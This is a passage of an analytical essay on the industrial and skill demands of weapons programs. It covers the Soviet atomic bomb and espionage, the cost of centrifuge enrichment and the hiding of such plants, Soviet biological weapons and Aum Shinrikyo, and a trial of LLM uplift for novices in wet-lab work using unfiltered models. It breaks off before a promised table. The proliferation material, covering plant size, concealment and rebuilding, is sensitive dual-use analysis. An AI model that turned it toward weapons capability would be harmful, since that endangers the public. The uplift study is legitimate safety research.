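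The National Academy's cost estimate for the American program was also too low, by a factor of 15 to 24. Roosevelt therefore committed to the program on good physics and a badly low estimate, while Heisenberg told Speer that the industrial task was too large for Germany, which was probably true.

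## The Soviet Union: a stolen design that still needed factories

The Soviet case comes closest to showing what happens when a state gets much of the science and design for a bomb from others. In 1941 Britain had the right physics but no plants. A spy passed Britain's findings to Moscow that autumn, and by the end of 1945 the Soviet Union also had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. It tested a copy on 29 August 1949.

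The Soviet Union also had good physicists. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes an unpublished 1941 paper in which Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the same figure as the MAUD Committee's. The German invasion that June stopped their work.

### What the spies supplied

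Ord lists the main intelligence that the Soviet Union received. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent a summary of the MAUD report. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium, which would work in a bomb. Until then they had believed that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which seemed to put one out of reach. They heard of implosion in March 1945, and that October Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, described the implosion bomb in great detail. According to Holloway, Fuchs also told them of the problem that had ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb. They could not have found it themselves, because they had no plutonium to measure.

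Much of the stolen material was about production. In July 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet program, reviewed 237 American reports. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) gives their main subjects: 55 dealt with uranium chemistry, 61 with reactors, 47 with enrichment by diffusion or centrifuge, and only ten with a uranium bomb. Ord describes the reports as abstracts or summaries, so they were no substitute for engineering drawings.

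The Soviet scientists still had to do some work to use the information. Kurchatov worried that the reports might be a deception, and checking the implosion design took many experiments and calculations. He also had to hide the source from most of his colleagues. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and the physicists then investigated them independently.

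The spies could not deliver the quantities of material a reactor needed. As The New York Review of Books explains, the Soviet Union had too little heavy water for one kind of reactor and too little uranium for the other.

### The search for uranium

For most of the war the program was small. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and its prison camps, asked for only about 400 more people.

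Stalin made the bomb a crash program on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He put Beria in charge of a committee that could give orders to any ministry, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

The Soviet government did not yet know where it would find enough uranium. That April its mines had employed 565 people, including builders. Donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore down from the Pamir Mountains. The United States had obtained ore from the Belgian Congo, and by the end of the war the Americans and British controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade supply.

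A Soviet search team found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. This material provided fuel for an experimental reactor in Moscow, which started on 25 December 1946. According to Holloway, Khariton remembered Kurchatov saying that the find had saved a year. The program relied on new mines to supply the production reactor, and most of them were outside the Soviet Union. The table gives Shamberg's figures in tonnes of uranium.

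| Year | Eastern Europe | Soviet Central Asia | Total | Eastern European share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 60 | not given | – | – |
| 1947 | 209 | 66 | 275 | 76% |
| 1948 | 447 | 136 | 583 | 77% |
| 1949 | 979 | 200 | 1,179 | 83% |
| 1950 | 1,623 | 258 | 1,881 | 86% |

The American plutonium program used about 500 tonnes of uranium. On these figures, the Soviet mines passed that total around April 1948, and the first Soviet production reactor started in June. The comparison is loose, because the American uranium fed three large reactors and turning ore into fuel takes time. But it suggests that mining strongly influenced the pace of the Soviet program. B. N. Chirkov, who directed the Central Asian mines, recalled Stalin telling him that Kurchatov thought a bomb was realistic within about five years if he could get the uranium.

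### Building and running the plants

The Moscow Electrode Plant had to replace all its equipment before it could make graphite pure enough for a reactor. Producing uranium metal went faster. Shamberg reports a Soviet claim that it took six months to master, compared with 23 in the United States. Nikolaus Riehl, one of about 200 specialists who came from Germany, helped the program. He had produced uranium metal for the German project, and his practical experience may have been worth more here than the stolen reports.

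About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, helped build the plutonium works in the Urals in 1947 and 1948. Hanford's construction workforce peaked at almost exactly the same number, but Hanford had three reactors, each designed for two and a half times the power of the single Soviet one. Stolen information evidently saved little construction labor.

The reactor reached its design power on 22 June 1948 but then broke down repeatedly. Holloway says it had to close for a year, while Shamberg dates the main shutdown from January to the end of March 1949. The shorter period is more plausible, because the works made its first small piece of plutonium metal in April 1949 and finished the plutonium parts for the bomb in early August. It could not have met those dates if the reactor had closed for a year after June 1948.

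The test followed within the month, so the bomb's designers were probably waiting for plutonium. A June 1946 decree had called for experimental bombs by September 1947, but the program missed that date by two years.

The diffusion plant, also in the Urals, did worse. The Smyth Report had persuaded Soviet scientists to use gaseous diffusion, and they also had the spies' reports, but they still had to develop their own barrier. Nine institutions competed to make one. Construction of the plant began in December 1945, with 7,000 prisoners at the site, but most of the building machinery did not arrive until 1948 and 1949. When the first stages started up in 1948, machines kept failing and the plant produced almost no highly enriched uranium.

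The managers consulted some of the German specialists, who were astonished by the size of the plant and could not help. Beria then gave the staff three months to fix it and hinted that they would otherwise go to prison. They replaced some of the machinery, but the uranium was still not enriched enough for a bomb, and an electromagnetic plant had to enrich it further. That uranium went into the second Soviet bomb, tested in 1951.

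According to Holloway, the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until that year, more than five years after the crash program began. Oak Ridge had shipped enough for a bomb within three years of the American project's official start, without knowing that any of its methods would work.

### Where the figure of 600,000 workers comes from

Prisoners did much of the work and the state set prices, so a total in rubles would be hard to compare with the American accounts. The size of the workforce is a better comparison. Wellerstein mentions estimates of about 600,000 people and notes that this is close to his own figure of half a million for the Manhattan Project.

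According to Holloway, the Soviet number is based on official data for 1951. About 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. Construction employed over 200,000, and the weapons laboratory and production plants employed about 100,000.

Wellerstein's comparison is probably misleading because his half million includes everyone hired over several years, while the Soviet figure seems to include only people at work in one year. The peak American workforce of 125,310 is a better comparison, and the Soviet workforce was almost five times as large. However, half of the Soviet workers were in mining and prospecting, while the American count leaves out the miners in the Congo. Excluding its miners and prospectors, the Soviet workforce was about 2.4 times as large as the American one.

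The figure also comes from two years after the first test, when the program was building more reactors. The Central Asian mining enterprise had just over 18,000 employees at the start of 1950, so the 1951 total of more than 100,000 for Soviet mining and prospecting implies either rapid growth or a broader count. The first bomb probably took fewer than 600,000 people, but the 1951 data do not show how many fewer.

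Many of the Soviet project's workers were prisoners. A Kirkus review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* mentions hundreds of thousands of them in the uranium mines and elsewhere. Using prison labor largely avoided the turnover that had troubled Hanford.

### How much time spying saved

According to Ord, people often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program one to two years, though nobody can know for sure. He says the historian Richard Rhodes based the two-year figure mainly on the Soviets' learning about the plutonium route in March 1943. Without spies, they would have learned of it in August 1945, presumably from the Smyth Report.

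Those dates are 29 months apart, but the program did not have the resources to make full use of that time. It produced its first ingot of pure uranium metal in December 1944 and had a process for making reactor graphite by August 1945. Both would have come later without the spies. But the German uranium for the experimental reactor did not reach the Soviet Union until the end of 1945, so the program probably lost some of its head start waiting for it.

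*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), a Windows on Theory blog post about one of Rhodes's books, also gives his estimate as two years but links it to details such as implosion and reactor poisoning. Shamberg cites several publications that estimate that copying the American design saved a year of work. Saving a year of design work did not necessarily bring the test forward by a year, because the plutonium was not ready until August 1949. The weapons laboratory began its research in the spring of 1947, so it would have had more than two years to produce its own design before then.

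The trouble at the diffusion plant made the stolen design more valuable. Holloway says that if highly enriched uranium had been available earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type weapon. With only plutonium, the Soviets needed implosion, and the spies had supplied an implosion design that worked.

Soviet physicists might well have eventually worked out implosion on their own. In 1948 the government set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb and gave only one of them Fuchs's information about American work. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, came up with the design the Soviet Union tested first, in 1953. Holloway likewise thinks Soviet scientists could have built an atomic bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

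The stolen design more plausibly saved about one year than two, because Soviet scientists could have done much of the design work while the plants were being built. By the participants' estimates, the uranium found in Germany saved about as much time as the stolen design.

Spying does not fully explain why the test surprised the United States. Five days before the test, according to the CIA, its analysts still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. Even if spying saved the Soviets two years, they would have tested in 1951 without it, which is still before mid-1953.

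### The value of knowing that a bomb works

The Soviet government had evidence from the autumn of 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but Beria suspected a trap and nobody acted on the evidence. German armies were also approaching Moscow, and a weapon that would take years to build could not help stop them. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, after reports of German work, but kept it small.

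In the summer of 1945, Stalin, Beria and Molotov knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, they still saw no need to speed up their own program, even with the first American test about to take place. Germany had already surrendered, so the war does not explain this lack of urgency. Hiroshima changed their view within two weeks. It removed the doubt about whether a bomb would work, but it also showed how destructive the weapon was and left Stalin with a rival who had it. Because these effects can't be separated, we cannot precisely measure from the decree of August 1945 how much it mattered just to know that a bomb would work.

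A government that knows a method works can also save money by dropping the alternatives. A plutonium-only Manhattan Project would have cost 37% as much as the real one. But according to Holloway, the Soviet Union followed every route, as the Americans had, to get a bomb as quickly as possible. This was reasonable because American success with a method did not guarantee that Soviet engineers could make it work on time, as the diffusion plant showed.

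### Four years against three

The Soviet crash program took four years to reach a test, about a year longer than the American one. The table divides both programs into stages, counting from the official start of the Manhattan Project on 13 August 1942 and from Stalin's decree of 20 August 1945. Durations are rounded to the nearest half month.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
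| Start of program to first experimental reactor | 3½ | 16 |
| Experimental reactor to first production reactor | 22 | 18 |
| Production reactor to bomb test | 9½ | 14 |
| **Total** | **35** | **48** |

Almost all the difference in time between the two projects arose before the first experimental reactor. After that, each country took about 32 months to test a bomb. The Soviets built their production reactor somewhat faster than the Americans had, but lost that time to breakdowns and slow plutonium production.

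The starting dates are partly arbitrary. American scientists had done much work on reactors before August 1942, which makes their first stage look short, and Kurchatov's laboratory had been working since 1943. The 32 months do not depend on either starting date.

The two figures match partly by coincidence, because the Soviet program had both advantages and handicaps. It had the stolen information, the Smyth Report, the German specialists and the certainty that a bomb was possible. But the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the western part of the country, and even with top priority the building sites could not get machinery immediately. In a richer country with its own uranium, the same information would probably have saved more time.

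One case cannot show how much more. If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, its program would otherwise have taken five or six years from August 1945 instead of four, so the stolen information shortened it by between a fifth and a third. Without the extra year before the first reactor, much of which was spent finding uranium, the Soviet program would have taken about three years, as long as the Americans took without a design to copy.

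## The gas centrifuge: how a better method shrank the plant

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb but still needed mines, reactors and tens of thousands of builders. The gas centrifuge is the best evidence that better ideas can sometimes remove the need for so much industry. In the early 1950s a small group of engineers fixed a machine that the Manhattan Project had abandoned. Afterward a country could enrich uranium for a bomb in a building the size of a school cafeteria.

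A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outward and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. The National Security Archive compares it to a machine that separates cream from milk. One pass through a centrifuge separates the isotopes far more than one pass through a porous barrier, so a centrifuge plant needs far fewer stages. It also needs much less power, because a spinning cylinder takes little energy to keep going, while a diffusion plant must pump gas through a new barrier at every stage.

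### Why the Manhattan Project dropped it

Centrifuges were an early favorite. By 1940, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, the leading American expert, was exploring their use in separating isotopes. In 1941 the government allocated nearly four times as much money to his work as to gaseous diffusion (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). But Beams's trial machines could not run for long without breaking down. The project cut centrifuges from its production plans in November 1942 and gave up on them altogether in 1944.

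Gaseous diffusion was hardly certain to work at the start of 1944, when K-25 still had no usable barrier, although the National Security Archive describes it as the more expensive but more certain choice. It differed from the centrifuge in how many people were working on the problem. According to the Nuclear Museum, Columbia University, Kellex and Union Carbide all ran major programs on the barrier, while all the centrifuge work went through Beams's laboratory. Wellerstein points out that the project tried many methods but usually gave each one to a single scientific leader, so nobody else was looking for the answer if that leader missed it.

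R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has written much of the history of the centrifuge. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) describes how the United States led in centrifuge design and then abandoned the technology while it was still immature. In a later article, which Wellerstein summarizes, Kemp argues that the machine could have worked during the war. The engineering solutions that eventually fixed it all predated the Manhattan Project, and most dated from around 1900. In his view, Beams had a flawed preliminary design that nobody developed fully.

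This is good evidence that a centrifuge plant was physically possible in 1945, but weaker evidence that the Army could have had one by then. The group that found the right design worked for several years and did not finish until 1953. Even teams that later started with published information took at least a year to get a machine ready for mass production, and the plant would have taken more time to build and run. For a centrifuge plant to contribute to a bomb in the summer of 1945, someone would probably have to have found the design by early 1943.

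### Prisoners finish the design

At the end of the war, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on enrichment. Max Steenbeck led a centrifuge group that included the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe. For years the group made little visible progress. According to a CIA report published by the National Security Archive, one returned prisoner told American intelligence that a colleague thought nobody could expect centrifuges to ever work on an industrial scale.

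By 1953 the prisoners and their Soviet colleagues had a reliable machine. Wellerstein calls their changes clever but hardly revolutionary. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957 and later replaced much of its diffusion capacity with centrifuges. Kemp recounts this history in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a book Sokolski edited for the US Army War College in 2014.

The prisoners went home in 1956 knowing the design, and within a year it had reached three countries. American intelligence officers interviewed one of them, West Germany hired two, and another explained the basic ideas to Dutch engineers in a long conversation at a conference. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission brought Zippe to Beams's university to reproduce the Soviet machine, and the government then published his reports.

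Officials soon regretted this. In 1960 the United States began persuading Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep further centrifuge research secret (Burr 2015). John McCone, the Commission's chairman, thought this might be almost impossible but "worth trying." Another Commission official estimated that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the machine. He was about right, since at least 20 countries eventually built or acquired one.

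The Commission also paid Union Carbide, which ran its Oak Ridge plants, to find out how hard it was to build and run centrifuges. According to Kemp, a team of no more than 15 people took 15 months to master the machine, make all its parts and run a group of centrifuges together. The team started from Zippe's work, which was also available to anyone else who could read his reports.

Borrowed knowledge helped centrifuge programs much more than it had helped the Soviet plutonium program. Zippe's reports described the small machine that enriched the uranium, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build a plutonium works after Fuchs described the implosion bomb.

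### How much smaller the plant became

Kemp's best-known comparison comes from a 2014 article that *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes at length. K-25 employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million. The Nuclear Museum puts the cost of K-25 at $6.5 billion in 2010 dollars, about 325 times as much.

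That ratio exaggerates the improvement, because K-25 made far more uranium. In 1946 K-25, with Y-12 finishing its product, supplied enough for about 13 Hiroshima bombs. Kemp's plant makes enough for one implosion bomb a year, which on his figures needs half as much uranium as a simple gun-type bomb. Oak Ridge's 1946 output would therefore have been enough for about 26 implosion bombs. On that basis, K-25 cost roughly $250 million per bomb of annual output, about 12 times as much as Kemp's plant. It also needed about 460 workers per bomb of annual output, roughly ten times the few dozen at Kemp's plant. Including Y-12's share of the cost and workforce would raise both ratios.

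The centrifuge made each bomb's uranium perhaps ten times cheaper and the smallest useful plant hundreds of times cheaper. The second change mattered more for the spread of nuclear weapons, because a centrifuge plant, unlike a diffusion plant, can start small and grow. Power needs fell just as sharply. According to the National Security Archive, Union Carbide estimated in 1960 that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts, compared with hundreds or thousands for a diffusion plant.

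Kemp's $20 million is an estimate and could easily be too low. In his chapter for Sokolski, he bases the cost of the machines on a German company's 1959 asking price and assumes that this price covered the company's costs. The figure also leaves out uranium mining and the design of the bomb. But the industry's later switch to centrifuges supports the general claim that they saved money, since companies competing on price would not have switched otherwise. British, Dutch and German partners founded Urenco in 1971 to sell enrichment by centrifuge, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. When Wood, Glaser and Kemp wrote *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, only two of the older diffusion plants were left, and centrifuges were about to replace them.

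Kemp's figure also allows a rough guess at how centrifuges would have changed the project's wartime costs. Twenty-six of his plants, enough to match Oak Ridge's output in 1946, would cost $520 million. At the Nuclear Museum's conversion rate for K-25, that is about $40 million in wartime dollars. In the table, the hypothetical project builds only this capacity and makes only uranium bombs. Amounts are in millions of dollars to the end of 1945.

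| Budget line | Actual project | Centrifuges only | Share of centrifuge-only total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Y-12 and S-50 | 1,005.5 | – | – |
| Centrifuge plant | – | 40 | 8% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | 156.0 | 156 | 32% |
| Special operating materials | 103.4 | 103 | 22% |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 74 | 15% |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 70 | 15% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 37 | 8% |
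| Hanford, Clinton Laboratories and heavy water | 443.8 | – | – |
| **Total** | **1,889.6** | **480** | **100%** |

This total is a quarter of what the project actually spent, and less than the $701 million a plutonium-only project would have cost. It probably still includes too much for utilities, because a small plant would not have needed most of Oak Ridge's. If the centrifuge plant had cost ten times as much as Kemp's figure implies, the total would have been about $840 million, or 44% of actual spending.

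Science would have made up about 30% of the smaller budget, and designing the bomb would have cost almost twice as much as the plant that enriched the uranium. The enrichment plants actually cost nearly 14 times as much as Los Alamos. No other change considered so far would have made design cost more than enrichment.

### Kemp's survey of national programs

Kemp also studied how other countries got their centrifuges. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he examined the history of 21 programs, worked through the technical requirements, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. The summary of *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) refers to twenty countries, so one of them presumably had two programs.

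Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that 13 of the 20 countries succeeded without outside help. Kemp himself gives 14 in the Sokolski volume, as does Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), so 14 is the better number. Kemp adds that 17 of the 20 began with small, simple machines.

The independent programs with known dates took 25 months on average to get a basic machine ready for mass production, with a standard deviation of 11 months. The American and British teams, each with no more than 15 technical staff, took about 15 months. Australia was the slowest, at almost six years, but it started with three people and never had more than six. The gap in labor was much smaller. The American and British teams each used at most 19 person-years, and the Australians used between 18 and 36.

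These programs also seem to have needed little tacit knowledge. The American and British engineers had no previous experience with centrifuges. For its first pilot plant, the British program hired unskilled workers, "milkmen" in one description, to make parts on an assembly line. Hanford, by contrast, turned away four out of five welders it tested.

Developing the machine is only the first part of the job. In 1960, and again in 1964, Union Carbide estimated how long different kinds of country would need to produce highly enriched uranium, starting from nothing. The National Security Archive gives the estimates, shown here in years.

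| Kind of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Partly industrial | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 | about 9 | about 7 |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8, with foreign help | not possible alone | about 9, with advisers and imported equipment |

The 1964 estimates are two or three years longer for countries working without American information. That difference is slightly more than the one to two years that spying is usually thought to have saved the Soviet Union. Union Carbide's own small team had by then succeeded in little over a year, so the company evidently expected that producing the machine in quantity and running a plant would take most of the time. Kemp agrees that this second stage is the larger effort but considers it technically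 easier.

Kemp would expect a program today to go faster, because engineers now have better tools and far more published research. But all 20 countries he studied acquired centrifuges, so their average time is a fair guide to how long success takes and little help in estimating how often programs fail.

### Why many later programs failed

Hymans (2012), in *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, found that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 had definitively failed, and that even the successful ones had usually taken far longer than expected. This is surprising if the technology was getting easier. Hymans looks for the explanation in how states run their projects. Hibbs (2013) concluded in a review of the book, *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, that organization and management will probably make all the difference between getting the bomb and failing.

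Kemp partly agrees with Hymans. He told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research and development program, and that their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. But he expects such cases to be a small minority in future, while the failure rate Hymans reports suggests they have been common.

Libya's centrifuge program ran for about 16 years before outsiders detected it, and it had help from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to several governments, but it never produced a weapon. Fifteen Americans had got a group of centrifuges working in less than a tenth of that time. Libya eventually gave up the program in return for sanctions relief and better relations with other countries.

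Iraq is harder to judge. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's book, Iraq and South Africa were the only countries whose foreign help was both technically sound and early enough to bring their programs forward. Iraq had help from experienced German engineers, but it still had no bomb when the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended its program. Poor management may have delayed the program by years, but nobody can know whether a few more years would have been enough.

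Pakistan did get a bomb by this route. Khan worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor and in 1975 stole designs and lists of suppliers. Kemp argues that the theft probably slowed Pakistan down, because the stolen design lacked important specifications and was for an advanced machine that was hard to make. Pakistan's engineers had to make compromises, so their machine performed worse than those most countries developed alone. But the theft may also have helped, since Kemp says that foreign designs sometimes won a program more money and political support. Burr adds that espionage was not enough, and that Khan's organization also had to buy equipment abroad through secret networks.

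The slowdown Hymans found may have causes besides bad management. Most projects since 1970 have been in poorer countries than the first ones were, and they have faced export controls, sanctions and sometimes air raids. These pressures can also make weak management worse. According to Nextgov, Kemp thinks export controls added to Libya's and Iraq's internal problems but could not stop a competent state.

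The small number of nuclear-armed states is poor evidence for either view, because most countries with centrifuges have never tried to build a bomb. Sweden and Italy both developed the technology themselves but did not use it to make a bomb. Kemp thinks such countries are content to have the option and value their economic and political ties more than a weapon.

### Haste and the wartime bill

Although enrichment could be so cheap, the Manhattan Project was enormously expensive. A post on the blog Windows on Theory argues that this was mainly because the bomb had to be finished in time for the war. The project pursued several approaches at once instead of choosing among them, and it spent more money to save time. The post adds that many countries later set up programs at much lower cost, and it suggests that, as a general rule, the cost of a new advance falls exponentially over time.

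The accounts support the first part of this argument. A plutonium-only project would have cost 37% as much as the real one, so up to 63% of the money went toward speed and insurance against failure. A government in less of a hurry could have tested one method at a time in pilot plants. But haste explains this spending only because no one yet knew which method would work.

Haste explains much less of the remaining $701 million. Overtime and high turnover made Hanford more expensive. A slower program could have managed with fewer reactors, but it would still have needed at least one, along with a chemical plant and uranium. The Livermore estimate for such a plant in the 1960s, without wartime pressure, was $60 million, a large industrial project for a small country.

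The later programs are weaker evidence than the post suggests, because they differed from the American one in other ways besides schedule. The countries running them knew that a bomb would work, most wanted only a few, and many could use centrifuges. The Soviet Union, which came next, took a year longer than the United States and employed more people.

The cost of enrichment fell when Steenbeck's group solved a problem that the Americans had stopped working on, and most of the fall came in that one step. The passing of time would not have been enough on its own. The United States had more than a decade after the war to return to the centrifuge, and had the money and the experts, but it built more diffusion plants. Someone else might eventually have solved the problem, because Dutch and German engineers were also working on centrifuges in the 1950s. The delay would have depended on who kept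 trying, which no general rule about costs can predict.

### Finding and bombing a small plant

A centrifuge plant is easy to hide as well as cheap. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein recounts how American intelligence located a Soviet diffusion plant with the help of a magazine photograph of an electrical control room, which analysts used to trace an unexplained flow of power. American analysts had no such clue to the Soviet centrifuge plants, and the United States learned of them only after the Soviet Union collapsed, some 34 years after the first one opened. It also missed China's program for many years.

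Programs that bought from abroad were easier to find. Intelligence agencies found several of Khan's customers, including Iran, by watching him. Kemp, citing newspaper reports, writes in Sokolski's volume that outsiders must have detected Iran's program before January 1991, within six years of its start. The National Security Archive says that the program remained largely secret until 2002. Both could be true if governments knew that the program existed long before the public learned of its plants.

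Once a plant is found, it can be bombed, but the results have varied. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it, apparently because it had depended on North Korea and could not do the work itself. Kemp thinks Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor strengthened Iraq's nuclear ambitions and pushed it toward centrifuges, which outsiders then failed to detect. He concludes that bombing is less likely to end a program that a country can rebuild by itself, unless the attack also kills most of the engineers.

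Iran is a much larger test of this. By 2014 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, according to Jenkins, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. On Kemp's reasoning, Iran is closer to Iraq than to Syria because it had its own program before it dealt with Khan, and its engineers have since spent decades building and running the machines. They would not have to repeat the roughly two years of development that a typical country needs, so the time to rebuild would depend mostly on making new machines and finding somewhere to put them.

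Any enriched uranium that survives an attack would shorten the work further, because centrifuges, like Y-12's calutrons, produce far more when their feed is already partly enriched. Enriched uranium is also much easier to move than a factory. The country would not need to replace everything it had lost, since a plant big enough for one bomb a year could be far smaller than the ones that were bombed.

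Secrecy would be harder to rebuild. The Soviet and Chinese plants went unnoticed partly because nobody had good evidence that they existed, while Iran's program has been closely watched for more than twenty years. Its engineers would have to buy parts, move material and run a new plant without being detected, and a second attack could destroy the plant before it had produced enough uranium for a bomb.

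## Biological and cyber weapons: how much industry they need

A government that wants a uranium bomb has to build or buy a centrifuge plant, and even the smallest is a factory. Biological and cyber weapons might not need a factory, because organisms reproduce and anyone can copy a computer program. Spending on them would then differ from spending on the bomb, where plants took most of the money and design took little. But to be comparable to the bomb, such a weapon would also have to be strategic, meaning that it could decide a war or coerce a state by itself.

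### The Soviet program's factories

The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program on record. It signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded the program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Estimates of the workforce in the 1980s rely heavily on the accounts of former officials and range from about 30,000 people for Biopreparat alone to about 60,000 for the whole program. The higher figure would be almost half the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

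The program also had large production plants. Unlike plutonium, which keeps for decades, living agents lose their strength in storage. Soviet planners therefore paid for factories that might never make a weapon, holding much of this capacity in reserve to start up if war approached.

The program was much like an atomic one in staff and plant. It is harder to say what the Soviet Union gained from it. The weapons were never tested in war. Because of the treaty, the government denied having them, so it could not openly use them to coerce anyone, and it already had nuclear weapons for that purpose.

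### Skill, management and secrecy

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that developing biological weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely achieves the expected results however much a government invests. In her view, tacit knowledge and the way managers organize the work usually limit a program more than equipment does.

Laboratory workers pass on tacit knowledge mainly by working side by side, but a weapons program usually gives its stages, from research to production, to different teams. If managers keep the teams apart, each has to rediscover what the previous one learned. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an earlier article by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *International Security*, adds that secrecy makes this worse, because a covert program has to restrict who may talk to whom. The Soviet program had to be covert because of the treaty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley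 subtitles her chapter on it "failed integration" and her chapter on the American program "scientific progress, operational failure".

The Manhattan Project also withheld information from its workers and still succeeded, so secrecy alone cannot explain failure. One difference may be the material. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, discusses problems that biological programs face and nuclear ones do not. Organisms vary and change, while an engineer can measure a centrifuge part and know whether it meets the specification. This may be why centrifuge programs were able to use unskilled assembly-line workers.

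Her evidence is good on how the programs worked. The scholars in ISSF's *Roundtable 9 3*, an academic discussion of the book, particularly admired her interviews with people who had taken part in the Soviet and American programs. Her evidence is weaker as a basis for forecasts. An online *Book review* lists her main cases as the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of missing skill from that of bad management or political interference, and all five date from before the large fall in the cost of reading and making DNA. A program that falls short of its planners' hopes can also still be dangerous.

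### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum is the best evidence that money and educated people are not enough to produce an effective biological weapon. It had thousands of followers, including some science graduates, and assets commonly estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody.

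The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. But the large chemical plant it had built never reached its planned output. Libya similarly bought centrifuge technology and never got a weapon from it.

According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, poor organization held back Aum and other small programs as well as large ones. That fits the record, but Aum was one unusual group, and another with the same money might have managed its scientists better. Some of Aum's failures were also simple mistakes that a competent adviser could have pointed out. If so, the important question is how far advice can make up for a group's lack of competence.

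### Agents that spread by themselves

The Soviet plants were large because the harm from an agent that does not spread between people depends on how much of it an attacker delivers. A contagious agent, by contrast, needs no mass production, because each infected person produces more of it. If every case leads to two more, a single case leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round of infection. The COVID-19 virus spread without any factory producing it, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

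The reply is right that production, the largest item in the Manhattan Project's budget, is unnecessary. But making the first working sample still takes skill, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument applies to that step. Natural pandemics are not evidence that a small group could produce one.

A contagious agent is also a poor tool of coercion, because the attacker cannot control where it spreads. A state that wanted to threaten others with one would first have to protect its own population. That might mean secretly developing a vaccine and producing tens of millions of doses, which takes a large pharmaceutical industry. The weapon is much better suited to mass murder than to winning a war, because a group that did not care who died would not need the vaccine.

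### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the missing skill AI could supply. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a goal for each task but no instructions.

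Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). So few people finished that the comparison shows very little. The researchers calculated that a trial with these completion rates had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

To get more out of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both no effect and more than a doubling. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so a modest benefit is more likely than none.

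The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known, including 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The table gives median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete the core sequence, along with the rates Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial.

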